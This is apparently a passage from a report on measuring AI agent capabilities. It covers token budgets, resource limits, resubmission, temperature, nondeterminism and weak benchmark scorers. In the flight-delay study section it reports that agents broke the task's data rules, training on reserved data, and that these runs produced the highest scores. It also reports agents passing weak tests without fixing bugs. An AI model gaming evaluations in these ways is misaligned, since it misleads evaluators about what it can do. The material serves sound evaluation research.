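Dividing the gain from one doubling of tokens by log10(2), which is about 0.3, converts it into a gain per tenfold increase. A curve counts as levelled off if this growth is below 1 percentage point, so the last doubling must have added less than 0.3 points. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, 0.3 points is one and a half runs, so two late passes are enough to class the curve as rising. On a benchmark with only 12 tasks, one late pass is enough. An evaluator can use the test as a warning that the cap may be too low, but it gives little idea of how much further the score would climb.

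Estimating performance at every budget from the same runs avoids the need for separate runs at each budget, but it assumes that an agent works the same way whatever budget it expects. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, makes this point in a July 2026 review of capability metrics. A person with a day to solve a problem will plan differently from one with a week. METR recommends telling both humans and agents their budget and how the evaluator will score them, though it does not know how much difference this makes in practice. If agents adapt well to their budget, a performance curve estimated from long runs will understate what they can do with a short budget.

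### How much larger budgets add

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. All six used the same simple scaffold, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. When the history of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model, so that the run could continue beyond the amount of text a model can take in at once. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback on its answers and five without.

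The study also includes AISI's earlier results on two hacking benchmarks, again with five runs per task but with a partly different set of models. Ten models attempted 71 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent must find a secret string, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Five models attempted The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens per run.

The study compares scores on the five main benchmarks at the usual published budget with scores at the larger one. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the highest.

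| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 |
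| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 |

The two large gains are averages over very uneven results. McFadyen and colleagues report them with margins of about ±10 and ±11 points, almost as large as the gains. On FrontierMath, 11.7 points is less than one and a half tasks.

SWE-Bench Pro's gain is small partly because the table counts only improvement beyond 16 million tokens. Published evaluations stop agents after 50 to 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues convert to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens. The budget matters much more when it is smaller. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator who stopped at 50 turns would probably have missed much of what these models can do.

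HealthBench differs because its usual budget is tiny and every model's curve levelled off within it. But hardly any of these runs came near 10 million tokens. The study used a second model to end a run when the agent had submitted essentially the same answer three or more times in a row, and all the HealthBench runs without feedback ended this way. The flat curve is good evidence that the models had nothing to add under this scaffold, but it doesn't show what several million tokens of productive work would achieve.

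How a run ends is useful evidence. On TerminalBench, 34.5% of runs without feedback used up their tokens, compared with at most 8% on each of the other four benchmarks. All six TerminalBench curves were still rising at 10 million tokens. A larger budget could plausibly turn some of those failures into passes, whereas an agent that keeps repeating a wrong answer needs a new idea or a hint.

On the capture-the-flag exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, later models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens than earlier ones did, but Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench showed almost no such trend. Most of the progress between generations came from solving more tasks (counting only those solved in at least two of the five runs) and solving them more consistently, while reductions in token use were less uniform. A low token cap can therefore make a new model look closer to its predecessor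 than it is.

### The institute's results on hacking tasks

The token budget matters most for dangerous capabilities on the hacking tasks, where all ten capture-the-flag curves were still rising at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 collaboration with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluation capped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models.

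Success rose by roughly the same number of points each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that passes 5% of runs at 2 million tokens and might pass 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run. The runs were cheap for a serious attacker, costing about $10 on average at the 50-million limit and always less than $60. Evaluators spend more because they need many tasks and many repeats. AISI warns that its samples show the trend but are too small to establish exact success rates.

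The cap also changes the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human time, that an agent can complete at a stated success rate. AISI estimates that the 80% horizon of current frontier models on its narrow hacking tasks is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year of releases is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI used the smaller budget for its earlier estimate that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months.

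*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) finds that extra tokens do not let every model succeed at every task. In data from public benchmarks, gains per extra token shrank in every release period, and the runs that used the most tokens usually did not have the highest scores. The shrinking gains fit AISI's results, since a constant gain per doubling means that each additional million tokens raises the score by less than the last. The two analyses differ over whether scores eventually stop rising. However, many of the benchmarks in Ruiloba Portilla's analysis are sets of exam questions, which give a model fewer chances to test its work than a server does. The curve for each release period also averages the ten top-scoring models at each budget, and these may not be the same models from one budget to the next.

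It is becoming harder to find out how far the curves continue. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models keep improving beyond the largest amount of computation they used on any one task in training, which would make dangerous capability evaluations much harder. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some frontier evaluations required hundreds of millions of tokens by August 2026. The institute released a tool that continues an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise or stable, which saves tokens for tasks where they could change the conclusion.

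### Memory, processors and time limits

An agent can also run out of memory or time on the computer where it works. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured the effect of these limits by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The strictest setting shut down the agent's environment as soon as it exceeded the resources recommended for the task, while the most generous had no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, which is often more than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard.

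The first part of this extra allowance mostly prevented crashes. When Anthropic tripled the limit from the recommended amount, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in scores was within the noise. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond three times the recommended amount, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4 points, so the agent must have been solving tasks it couldn't solve before.

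For example, one task asks the agent to fit a statistical model, and some agents begin by installing a large set of data science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the installation exhausts the memory before the agent has written a line of its solution. An agent that writes the mathematics from scratch succeeds under the same limit. Both approaches are competent, so the available memory determines which one passes. In a second experiment, on 227 problems from the software benchmark SWE-bench with ten runs of each, five times the usual memory added only 1.54 points, presumably because those tasks need less memory.

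Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed resource allowance and a higher limit at which the system ends the run. Scores at the two levels should differ by no more than noise. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the resources match. Terminal-Bench adopted this method for version 4.0 and set an eight-hour time limit on every task. Leading models now rarely or never reach that limit, although Claude Sonnet 5, which used over three times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5, sometimes did.

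### Submitting again, with and without feedback

Most benchmarks accept one answer per run. McFadyen and colleagues instead allowed up to 999, and after each submission the scaffold prompted the agent to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. In half the runs, the only response was "Your answer has been saved". In the other half, the agent received *oracle feedback*: the scaffold reported whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. On HealthBench, which awards partial credit, the feedback was the number of points the answer earned.

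The table shows how many points resubmission added to the first submission's success rate. For this analysis, McFadyen and colleagues converted HealthBench scores into passes and failures, setting the pass mark at the median score of 0.38.

| Benchmark | Without feedback | With oracle feedback | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | +17.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | +14.4 |
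| HealthBench Hard | +12.7 | +15.7 | +14.2 |
| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 | +10.4 |
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | +6.4 |

Resubmission helped on every benchmark, but feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. An agent on TerminalBench or FrontierMath can run its code and see that something is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agent had no tools, so being told its answer was incorrect was often its only reason to keep looking. With feedback, agents needed 13 submissions to achieve 90% of the total gain on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with three on FrontierMath.

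An agent with thirteen tries at a question may succeed by guessing. With feedback, it would solve any five-option question within five submissions by trying each option. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason. Some of the 25-point gain may still come from informed guessing, because a question with a short exact answer may have only a few plausible candidates, and the agent can use the feedback to rule them out one at a time.

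Extra submissions also give the scorer more chances to make a mistake. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its verdicts against two stronger models. The judge had accepted one of 2,186 incorrect submissions. At that rate, ten attempts would produce a false pass in only about 0.5% of cases, even if errors were independent. The judge had also rejected 12% of correct answers, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the gain.

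HealthBench is less secure because the judge made large errors. It overscored 17% of the sampled submissions by at least 0.2, when the pass mark was 0.38. McFadyen and colleagues reply that the errors cancel out because the judge underscored about as many. They would cancel in an average, but this analysis takes the best score in each run, which favours submissions that the judge overrated. The errors were concentrated in certain questions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

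Whether oracle feedback is fair depends on what the result is supposed to predict. An attacker gets this feedback automatically from the server under attack, and a programmer gets much of it by running tests. McFadyen and colleagues consider it realistic where such checks already exist and less so for open-ended expert reasoning. If a model passed a test of medical advice only because the evaluator kept telling it to try again, the pass would be poor evidence of how it would advise a patient.

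Counting any correct submission as a pass is also a problem when the agent gets no feedback. An agent may submit the right answer second, then abandon it and finish with a wrong one, and the evaluation still records a pass. Someone relying on the agent would probably have used the last answer. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the runs without feedback by their first or last submission instead, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often abandoned a right answer, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct solution kept it. The capability curves have the same weakness. They count a run as successful from its first correct answer onwards, so they cannot fall even when an agent spoils its work by continuing.

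A pass under this rule shows that the agent can produce the right answer, but not that it can recognise which answer is right. Recognising the right answer matters less to an attacker who can test each answer than to one who gets a single chance. In a small pilot, a language model that picked among the answers recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks.

### One long run or ten short ones

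An evaluator with a budget of 10 million tokens for a task can allow one run of 10 million or ten runs of 1 million. If the task takes at least 2 million tokens, all ten short runs will fail and the long one may pass. If the agent usually either solves the task early or commits to a wrong idea, ten short runs are better. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by counting a task as solved if any of the ten short runs passed, which is pass@10 with the total budget held fixed.

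| Benchmark | One run with the whole budget | Ten runs with a tenth each | Total budget above which ten runs do better (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

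Restarts helped most on the two benchmarks of self-contained questions, where a run can succeed in a few thousand tokens. On the other three, the agent has to build something in its environment, and ten runs were better than one only when the total budget was close to the maximum tested. Dividing a smaller budget leaves every run too short. The 28-point gain on HealthBench is probably inflated, because picking the best of ten runs also favors runs that the judge mistakenly scored too high.

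On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from restarts than older ones, though with only six models this trend is only descriptive. On FrontierMath, the newer models GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, and Claude Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models get more out of a single long run. They can recover from a wrong turn that would have trapped an older model until it was restarted. They also pass more tasks in a single run, so the other nine runs have fewer left to add.

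Many short runs, the traditional way to test a model generously, may therefore understate what the newest models can do on the long tasks that matter most for safety. An attacker can spend tokens on many short runs or on fewer long ones, whichever works better, so a test of what an attacker could achieve has to try both.

### When a large budget pays for blind search

The points so far favor larger budgets, but a larger budget also allows more guesses. Suppose a four-digit code protects the practice server. An agent that learns nothing about the server can still get in by trying all 10,000 codes. A token cap would hardly stop it, because a script that tries every code takes only a few hundred tokens to write. To limit this kind of search, the evaluator has to cap or count the login attempts.

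METR's review quotes a warning from *AI Agents That Matter*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, that pursuing accuracy alone can lead to unlimited cost. The paper's example is AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from close to 0% on a single try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. When an agent can easily check its answers, success that comes from many retries can be mistaken for skill.

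One defence is a *retry baseline*, which measures what repetition alone would achieve for the same money. Suppose an elaborate agent costs $20 per task and passes 80% of tasks, while a plain model costs $1 per attempt and has a 10% chance of passing any task on each attempt. Twenty independent attempts by the plain model also cost $20, and at least one passes 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). If a check can identify the successful attempt, the elaborate agent's score is not evidence of better planning. The comparison controls for cost but does not show how either agent reached its answers.

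Another defence is to count what the agent does to its environment. *ARC-AGI-3* is a benchmark of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover by acting what the controls do and how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its technical report, introduces a score based on the number of actions taken. *VISTA* (2026) gives the full formula for a completed level:

- level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

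Here a is the number of actions the agent took, and h is roughly the median number among people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. An agent that takes 100 actions where the human figure is 10 scores 1%. An agent that takes twice the human figure scores 25%, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels are weighted 1 to 5, so an agent that completes only the first three can score at most 6/15, or 40%, however efficiently it plays them.

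Under this rule, an agent that completes a level by trying everything scores close to zero. Thinking for a long time before acting carries no penalty, because the rule counts only actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests that the benchmark's organisers ran in 2026. At its highest reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% with a scaffold that carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. With a second scaffold that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, it scored 98.6% at the same setting and 99.9% at a slightly lower one. With the second scaffold and the highest setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

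Blind search is very unlikely to have produced that result. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems would still need many more actions than people even when they completed a game, and says that brute-force methods still do. The comparison is with about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles, so the result doesn't rank Astra against experts. It does show that Astra wasted few actions, and wasted actions are the concern with blind search. The model was the same in both scaffolds, so the difference between their results shows how much of a model's ability a poor setup can hide.

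A low action score is harder to interpret, because the agent may have searched blindly, or it may have explored widely, understood the game and then played it well. In some tasks, wasted actions may not matter. An attacker, for example, may not care about a hundred wasted commands unless a defender is watching for them. The score also leaves out search done outside the game. In a separate test with code execution, Astra wrote its own models of the games and searched for solutions in them, which doesn't count as actions in the game. This search works only if the agent has first worked out the rules correctly, so it isn't blind.

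A third approach compares what agents and people spend to get the same result. METR (2026) proposes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. To find it, researchers plot score against spending for both and find where the curves cross. METR illustrates the method with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR says that spending should include the cost of running experiments as well as tokens. If an agent improves the program only by trying thousands of random changes, its spending therefore includes the cost of testing all of them.

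The measure has no finite value where agents beat people at every budget, and it is unstable where the two curves have similar slopes. It also measures price, which does not necessarily show how an agent succeeded. A script that tries 10,000 door codes costs far less than an hour of an expert's time, so blind search would do very well in the comparison.

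## Sampling temperature and other sources of randomness

Two runs of an agent with the same task, budget and tools can end differently. One cause is the random choice of tokens, which depends on the temperature setting, so changing the temperature can also change p, the agent's probability of success.

### How temperature changes a choice

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in agents, give the standard formula for turning these scores into probabilities at temperature T. Its name is softmax:

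- P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here exp(x) means e^x, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Raising the temperature shrinks the gaps between scores and gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and lowering it does the opposite. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so most software picks the token with the highest score.

Suppose the agent in the hacking exercise can start by reading the login page's code, which leads to the flaw, or by guessing passwords, which leads nowhere. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each move as a single token and ignore all other tokens. If the right move scores 1 below the wrong one, the agent chooses it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(1/T)) at temperature T. The table also gives the opposite case, where the right move scores 1 above the wrong one.

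| Temperature | Chance of the right move if it scores 1 lower | Chance if it scores 1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |

Testing only at temperature 0 can hide an ability or make an unreliable one look certain, because the agent always picks the move it scores highest. Suppose the first move decides whether a run succeeds. An agent that scores a wrong move higher than the right one fails every run at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the same agent might pass 27% of its runs, which would give it a 79% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. An agent that scores the right move higher passes every run at temperature 0 but might still fail 27% of its runs at temperature 1.

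Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested four small and mid-sized models on coding, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 or more temperatures. On nearly every question, the success rate either started at 100% and fell as the temperature rose, or started at 0%, climbed to a single peak and then fell. Some questions in the second group were easy. Their peak came at a temperature very close to zero, so a little randomness was enough to move the model off a wrong answer.

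### Temperature and repeated attempts

The best temperature depends on how many attempts count. For example, a benchmark might have four tasks like the one above, with the right first move scoring 1 higher on three tasks and 1 lower on the fourth.

| Temperature | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 62% | 95% |

At a higher temperature, the agent sometimes fails the three tasks that it would otherwise always solve. With five attempts per task, it almost always solves those three at least once, and it usually solves the fourth too. Chen and colleagues reported this effect in their 2021 Codex paper, where the best temperature for a model with 679 million parameters was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

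Orly and colleagues explain why the effect of temperature depends on the number of attempts. With k attempts, temperature mainly affects whether a model solves questions that take roughly k attempts. The model will solve much easier questions at almost any reasonable temperature and fail much harder ones at every temperature. An evaluator who tunes the temperature for single runs and then reports pass@100 may therefore understate what the model can achieve with many attempts.

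The effect is less clear for agents. In *Devstral* (2025), Mistral AI and All Hands AI tested a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Its pass@1 was between 42% and 44% at all four. Its pass@4 was about 62% at the two lower temperatures and 59% to 60% at the two higher ones, the reverse of what the developers expected. These differences are small and may be noise. But even at 0.1, pass@4 was almost 19 points higher than pass@1, so the runs varied enough for retries to help.

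*Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025) found that temperatures near 1 raised hacking agents' solve rates, particularly for strong models such as Claude. The relationship was not linear, and lower temperatures were still reasonable for work that needs precision.

An agent can fail because its sampling temperature is too low or too high. *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark in which two agents cooperate to defuse a bomb in a video game, found that models at temperatures of 0.3 or below got stuck repeating unproductive thoughts and actions, and used 0.6 for every model. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested higher temperatures by running a small coding agent on 100 software issues. With ordinary sampling, the agent resolved 34% of the issues at temperature 1 and none at 1.5 or 2. At temperature 2, it produced several malformed commands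 in its first few turns and never submitted an answer. A sampling rule that excludes very unlikely tokens nearly eliminated the malformed commands, so those failures show little about the agent's ability to repair software.

Long runs make high temperatures riskier because errors accumulate. Suppose a task takes 20 moves, and at each one the right move has a logit 3 higher than the only alternative. The chance of making all 20 correctly is 95% at temperature 0.5, 38% at 1 and 2% at 2. Real agents can recover from some wrong moves, so their success rates should fall less steeply.

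### Sixty thousand runs on software repair

Bjarnason and colleagues conducted the largest test of these effects on agents, using SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and tested each of the six pairs at its model's recommended temperature and at 0. They ran each of the 500 tasks ten times in each of the 12 configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs.

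Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A gain of 2 or 3 points based on a single run of each agent may therefore be noise. The table gives the average score, with the standard deviation across the ten runs in brackets.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
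| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Temperature 0 didn't make the scores steadier for any of the six pairs, and for four of them the standard deviation was higher. Its effect on the average score depended on the model. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, while Devstral-2 hardly changed. But Devstral-2's recommended temperature is only 0.2, so the comparison is weak evidence of how it would do at 1.

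DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with further training for coding. In R2E-Gym, the scaffold used for that training, it beat Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points when each model ran at its recommended temperature, but scored 3 points lower than Qwen3-32B when both ran at temperature 0. An evaluator who set both models to 0 to make the comparison fair would have concluded that the extra training made the model worse.

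Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at temperature 1, the median first difference came at the fifth token, about 0.5% of the way through the run. Greedy decoding, at temperature 0, delayed the median to the 56th token but did not prevent the runs from differing.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change the Paginator class in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run assumed where the file was, searched only there and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

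The example shows how a small difference can affect the result, but it doesn't prove that the change in wording caused the failure. Almost any two runs differ early, even when both pass. To test whether the wording mattered, an evaluator could restart the agent many times from each version of the sentence and compare the success rates.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

Computers store these scores with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10^20 from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

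The same request can produce slightly different scores when the server is busy and when it is quiet. The main cause is that a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes how the processor divides up its sums, and so the order of the additions. Another common explanation is that the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this rarely matters when a model is generating text. *DiFR* (2025) notes that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only some of their parts, other people's requests can also affect which parts process a token.

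These differences are tiny, but at temperature 0 they can determine which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks. Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". An agent's run may contain many thousands of tokens, which gives near-ties many more chances to occur.

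The lab fixed this with routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical, but processing was slower. A separate batch of test requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the average slowdown to about 34% in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. SGLang also lets users fix the random seed for each request, so they can exactly repeat a run at a temperature above 0.

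Such fixes work only if the model, software and hardware stay the same. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the type and number of graphics processors and the precision of the stored numbers can change a model's answers and its accuracy. Evaluators who use a model through a company's servers usually control none of these factors.

The agent's environment can also vary between runs. A web page may change, or a tool may time out. The Devstral developers point out that even a file's modification time can enter the prompt and alter what follows. To reduce this variation, evaluators can replay saved copies of pages and tool results, or build tools that always respond identically. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used ten simulated tools of this kind, so any difference between runs had to come from the model.

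Repeating a run exactly helps evaluators find out why it failed, but it doesn't help them estimate the success rate p, because a thousand identical runs contain no more information about p than one. To estimate p, evaluators need independent runs at the temperature they care about, each with a different seed.

### When evaluators cannot set the temperature

Some leading models no longer let users set the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, says that Anthropic removed the temperature setting in Claude Opus 4.7 and that OpenRouter will ignore any value a user sends. An evaluator whose old code still requests temperature 0 could therefore report a setting that had no effect. *SWE-Doctor* (2026), a study of software repair agents, found no temperature control for GPT-5.4 either.

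Evaluators generally set the temperature where they can and accept the default where they can't. The SWE-Doctor tests used the default for GPT-5.4 and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) ran OpenAI's models at 1 because they did not support 0, Gemini 3 Pro at 1 because Google recommended it, and Anthropic's models at 0. These choices are fine for comparing two scaffolds on the same model, but a comparison between models mixes differences in ability with differences in temperature.

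Giving every model the same temperature doesn't fully solve the problem, because models respond to temperature differently. On mechanics problems in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), one small model's score fell from 54% at temperature 0 to 42% at temperature 1, while two newer models' scores barely changed. The GPTNT developers prefer a single value because tuning each model separately would mix the model's ability with the effect of tuning.

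When testing for a dangerous capability, the default temperature is a reasonable choice if attackers would reach the model through the same service, since they can't change the setting either. Anyone who has the model's weights can choose the temperature, so evaluators should test open-weight models at several temperatures.

### Fifty-two runs of the same task

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured the combined effect of all these sources of randomness on a single task. The agent starts with a working program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and has up to 40 experiments to improve it. The score is the chance that the final program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights the agent never sees. The starting program scores 0.7148.

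Three agent programs each made 52 runs with each of two open-weight models under fixed settings. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data. Among the rest, the average scores of the six pairings lay within 0.0095 of each other, while the typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107. If an evaluator ran two agents on the same model three times each and compared the averages, the weaker agent would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

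Retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so most of this variation came from differences in the programs the agents wrote. The study can't separate the effect of sampling from that of changes on the companies' servers, so it measures the variation a user would see, not the effect of temperature.

Even so, all 302 runs that kept to the rules improved on the starting program. One run was enough to show that these agents could improve it, but not which agent was best. Part of the improvement was specific to 2006, the year of the flights used for tuning and scoring. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested these programs, and 144 more from a larger model, on flights from 2007. The average gain fell by two thirds, and 33 of the 446 programs did worse than the starting program.

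The ten runs that broke the rules included the seven highest scores in the study. Five trained on data reserved for checking the program, and the other five used information from the whole batch of flights they were supposed to predict one by one. Without these ten runs, the best score falls from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Anyone who repeated the task many times and kept the top result would probably have picked a program that broke the rules.

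## Success criteria that are too loose or too strict

The rule-breaking flight-delay programs scored well because the score measured only their final predictions. A scorer can also be too strict and fail sound work.

### Two conditions, four errors

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) connects a score to a skill through the two conditions from the first section. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the skill, and outcome validity means that it passes if and only if it completes the task. Each condition can fail in two directions, as the practice server illustrates.

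| | Too loose | Too strict |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The secret string is also in a public log file, so an agent can find it without hacking | The server has crashed, so no agent can reach the string |
| Scorer | It accepts any string of the right length | It rejects the right string because of a trailing space |

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and added a third part on how developers report the flaws they can't remove. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven failed at least one check on the task, seven failed at least one on the scorer, and all ten fell short on reporting. In their published scores, only Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, passed every task and scorer check. An agent on Cybench has to submit an answer that is too complex to guess and is stored on a machine the agent can't read directly.

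### Passes that need no skill

The scorer in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, compares the final database with the correct one. For some tasks it also checks for a required piece of text in the agent's replies. 38% of the airline tasks are intentionally impossible. For example, a customer may ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the ticket and refuse. The correct final state is then an unchanged database, so an agent that returns nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues found that this idle agent scores 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scores 35%. The idle agent's pass^k is also 38% for every k. An agent that prints the whole database scores 40%, because the database contains the required text.

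τ³-bench, the successor to the benchmark of Yao and colleagues, has since corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks and tightened the scoring. According to Princeton's page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults; *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26. Neither description mentions passes by agents that do nothing, so anyone who uses these versions should run such an agent first.

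WebArena, which tests agents on websites, has a similar weakness. For some tasks, its scorer searches the agent's reply for the correct answer and ignores everything else, so a reply that lists many possible answers can pass. For others, a language model judges the reply. In one of these tasks, the agent must work out how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes, but the judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive. The judge also accepted empty replies on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults inflate scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

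ServiceNow's *WebArena Verified* repairs success criteria in WebArena that were too loose or too strict, following an audit of all 812 tasks. It compares values by type instead of searching for text, and it checks the website's database when a task should change something. An agent must also state what kind of operation it performed and give a specific code for the outcome, such as "permission denied". An empty reply no longer counts as recognising that a task is impossible.

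SWE-bench gives an agent a bug report from a real software project and runs unit tests on the repair. In one task, a curve-fitting function in the charting library seaborn fails when data are missing. The test uses data with values missing from the same rows in both columns. An agent from IBM submitted a repair that drops missing values from each column separately, then stops with an error if the columns differ in length. The repair passes the test but still fails when a value is missing from only one column.

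Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that agents can pass 5.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 7.7% in SWE-bench Lite, without fixing the bug, because the tests are too weak to catch the failure. Correcting this lowers scores by about 2%, but it changes 24% of leaderboard positions on Verified and 41% on Lite. Weak tests therefore affect the ranking of agents more than the estimate of any one agent's performance.

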